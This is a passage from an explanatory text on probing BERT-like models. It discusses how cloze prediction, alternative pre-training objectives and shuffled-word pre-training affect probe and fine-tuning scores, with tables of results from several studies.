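| Label | Cloze prompt | Fillers to compare | When ordinary text calls for the distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Ekeus ___ for Baghdad | verbs and nouns | in almost every sentence |
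| Entity type | Baghdad is a ___ | "city", "company", "man" | when a name or its description is missing |
| Sentiment | The plot never starts. It was ___ | "great", "terrible" | when the text gives an opinion |
| Inference | The shop has shut for good? ___, the shop is closed | "yes", "maybe", "no" | rarely |

The link between predicting a word and knowing its label is strongest for parts of speech, because nearly every masked word has one and a guess from the wrong class is usually a bad guess. Predicting a missing name also depends on its type, since the blank in "___ was born in 1946" should be filled by a person's name. The link is weaker for where a name ends, although predicting the word after "New" may require knowing whether a place name continues.

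Sentiment affects fewer words. In a film review, "film", "the" and "actor" are about as likely whether or not the writer liked the film, so the network can learn about sentiment from only some of the masked words. Opinions are even rarer in Wikipedia, which supplied most of BERT's training text.

Ordinary text rarely uses the format of the cloze prompt for inference. The fillers are also less distinct, because "maybe" and "yes" can both suit a hypothesis that is likely but not certain. And when a probe is trained on an inference dataset, BERT usually receives the two sentences without the prompt, so it has no blank to fill that would require computing the answer.

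If this argument is right, the gap between the trained and untrained networks should be largest for parts of speech, followed by entity types, sentiment and inference. This order should hold when each gap is measured as a share of the full range, rather than in points. The prediction is rough because the theorems apply only to the trained network, and the untrained one may already do well on sentiment.

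### Pre-training on tasks with little to do with language

If predicting words is what makes labels readable, training on something else should make them harder to read. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, trained BERT-base from scratch with five objectives on the same books and Wikipedia text:

- predicting masked words
- detecting words that had been shuffled or replaced at random
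- predicting only the first character of a masked word
- adding up the character codes of a masked word and predicting the remainder after division by 5
- predicting one of five classes assigned to each masked token at random

For example, the codes for "cat" are 99, 97 and 116. They add up to 312, which leaves a remainder of 2.

They then trained probes on the CLS vector for nine sentence tasks and reported the best layer for each. The table compares their results with those for an untrained BERT from Jawahar and colleagues' earlier study. The last two columns are calculated from the nine scores.

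| Pre-training objective | Tense of main verb (%) | Subject singular or plural (%) | Neighbouring words swapped (%) | Average of nine tasks (%) | Lead over untrained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 63.8 | 67.4 | 50.1 | 58.2 | – |
| Masked words | 88.5 | 87.4 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 18.3 |
| Shuffled or random words | 87.8 | 88.7 | 91.3 | 78.1 | 19.9 |
| First character | 86.0 | 88.9 | 85.0 | 76.4 | 18.2 |
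| Character codes | 88.7 | 89.1 | 82.7 | 76.1 | 18.0 |
| Random classes | 72.1 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 67.3 | 9.1 |

Training a model to add up character codes produces almost the same gap as training it to predict words. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that the training data and model size may matter more than the objective.

The character-code task is closer to word prediction than it looks, though. A word always has the same remainder, so the best way to predict the remainder is to work out which words fit the blank and add up the probabilities of those with the same remainder. People would find this task baffling, but a network can still predict better by learning which words suit which contexts.

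The result shows that the log-odds argument is incomplete. An output layer with five classes has only four independent log-odds, and none of them corresponds to tense or number. The probes still read both properties as well as they did after masked-word training. The network must therefore make these properties readable during the computation that leads to its prediction, and not only in the final word scores. The probes could be non-linear, so a linear probe might have more trouble reading some of the labels.

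Predicting random classes is the only objective that doesn't reward learning about language, yet it produced half the usual gap. In an eight-layer version of the network, a probe identified tense with 86.1 percent accuracy when the network had been trained on random classes and 85.9 percent when it had been trained on masked words. If each masked token kept its random class whenever the text was repeated, the network could lower its loss by memorising contexts, which might make differences between sentences easier for a probe to read. The 12-layer network may also have trained badly on this task.

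The untrained scores come from another study, so part of the 9-point lead could also reflect differences in procedure. To rule this out, Alajrami and Aletras would need to probe untrained copies of their own networks. Until then, a 9-point gap on these tasks is weak evidence that a network has learned anything about language.

The pre-training objective matters more after fine-tuning, especially for inference. On MNLI, the network trained on masked words scored 81.4 percent, compared with 76.8 percent for the one trained on character codes and 67.5 percent for the one trained on random classes. On sentiment, the scores were 90.6, 87.9 and 81.7 percent, in the same order.

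Smaller changes to masked-word training hardly affect probe scores. Samuel and colleagues compared masking word pieces, whole words and longer stretches of text, with and without two kinds of next-sentence prediction. The average over five edge-probing tasks stayed between 95.1 and 95.3, against 73.1 for random weights. Even a quarter of the usual training steps gave 95.0. The choice of objective mattered much more for Dervishi and colleagues' linear probes on inference, so these five tasks may be too easy to show differences between objectives.

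### Pre-training on shuffled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) kept the masked-word objective but changed the training text. They trained RoBERTa-base on books and Wikipedia with the words in each sentence shuffled. They trained another version on words and names drawn at random according to their frequency, which removed information about which words tend to occur together.

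The table shows results for frozen networks. The last column tests word prediction directly. It shows how often the network assigns a higher probability to the verb form that agrees with the subject than to the one that doesn't. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Training text | Part of speech, web text (%) | Part of speech, Penn Treebank (%) | Tense of main verb (%) | Neighbouring words swapped (%) | Verb agreement (%) |
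|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.8 | 93.1 | 87.8 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled sentences | 80.8 | 87.8 | 87.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| Words drawn by frequency | 79.8 | 84.2 | 68.5 | 57.4 | 65.4 |

Shuffling the words in a sentence lowers the linear part-of-speech probes' scores by 5 to 8 points, has no effect on tense scores and removes most of the network's ability to detect swapped words. Tense scores probably do not change because past-tense verbs tend to share a sentence with words such as "yesterday" and with other past-tense verbs, whatever the order. The agreement test reveals a failure that the tense probe does not detect.

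The network trained on words drawn by frequency matters most for interpreting a gap between trained and untrained networks. Its training text had no grammar, but a linear probe on it still tagged 79.8 percent of the web text correctly, compared with about 63.5 percent for one on Ray Choudhury and Kalra's random BERT. The 16-point difference is rough because the two studies used different networks and probe settings, but it suggests that training can produce much of the gap without teaching a network how words combine. Masked-word training sometimes requires a network to reproduce a visible word, which may make words easier to identify in the last layer and so help a probe that memorises each word's tag.

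A network trained on such text would therefore be a stricter baseline than random weights. Normal pre-training beats it by 9 points for parts of speech on both datasets and by 19 points for tense. Most of the tense lead remains when the sentences are shuffled, so that part must come from which words occur together. For parts of speech on the web text, nearly all of the lead depends on word order.

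Sinha and colleagues did not probe a network with random weights, but they did fine-tune one.

| Starting weights | SST-2 (%) | MNLI (%) | QNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.0 | 65.7 | 62.2 |
| Words drawn by frequency | 83.2 | 71.9 | 66.9 |
| Shuffled sentences | 90.4 | 82.6 | 89.1 |
| Normal text | 93.8 | 86.1 | 92.5 |

Pre-training on shuffled sentences gives 72 percent of the normal benefit over random weights for sentiment, 83 percent for MNLI and 89 percent for QNLI. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't require normal word order in pre-training. The networks could still learn about word order from the labelled examples, which were not shuffled, so these percentages might be lower for probes on frozen networks.

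Sinha and colleagues conclude that BERT-like models succeed mainly by learning which words occur together, rather than by rediscovering grammar. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) replies that the shuffled text still contained information about order. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed together and in order. Shuffling a short sentence also often leaves some neighbouring words side by side by chance.

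To test for this information, Ravishankar and colleagues trained a linear probe to judge which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, the probe was right 80.4 percent of the time on the normal network, 71.8 percent on the shuffled one, and only 50.2 percent on one trained without position vectors. A network therefore still learns some word order from shuffled pre-training, so the scores in the tables above may understate how much order matters.

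Word order may also matter little because readers can often infer it. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to put shuffled test sentences back in a likely order. Shuffling lowered scores on almost all the tasks, but the loss was small or absent after the model reordered the words. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) tested Sinha and colleagues' networks on word analogies and found only slight differences between networks trained on normal and shuffled text. Networks with random weights or no position vectors did much worse.

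Some tasks need the actual word order. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", we can tell who "he" is only if we know who explained the theory to whom. Ravishankar and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on this kind of problem and several other tasks that depend closely on context. The shuffled network trailed the normal one by an average of 8.1 points, compared with 3.3 points on the tasks Sinha and colleagues had used.
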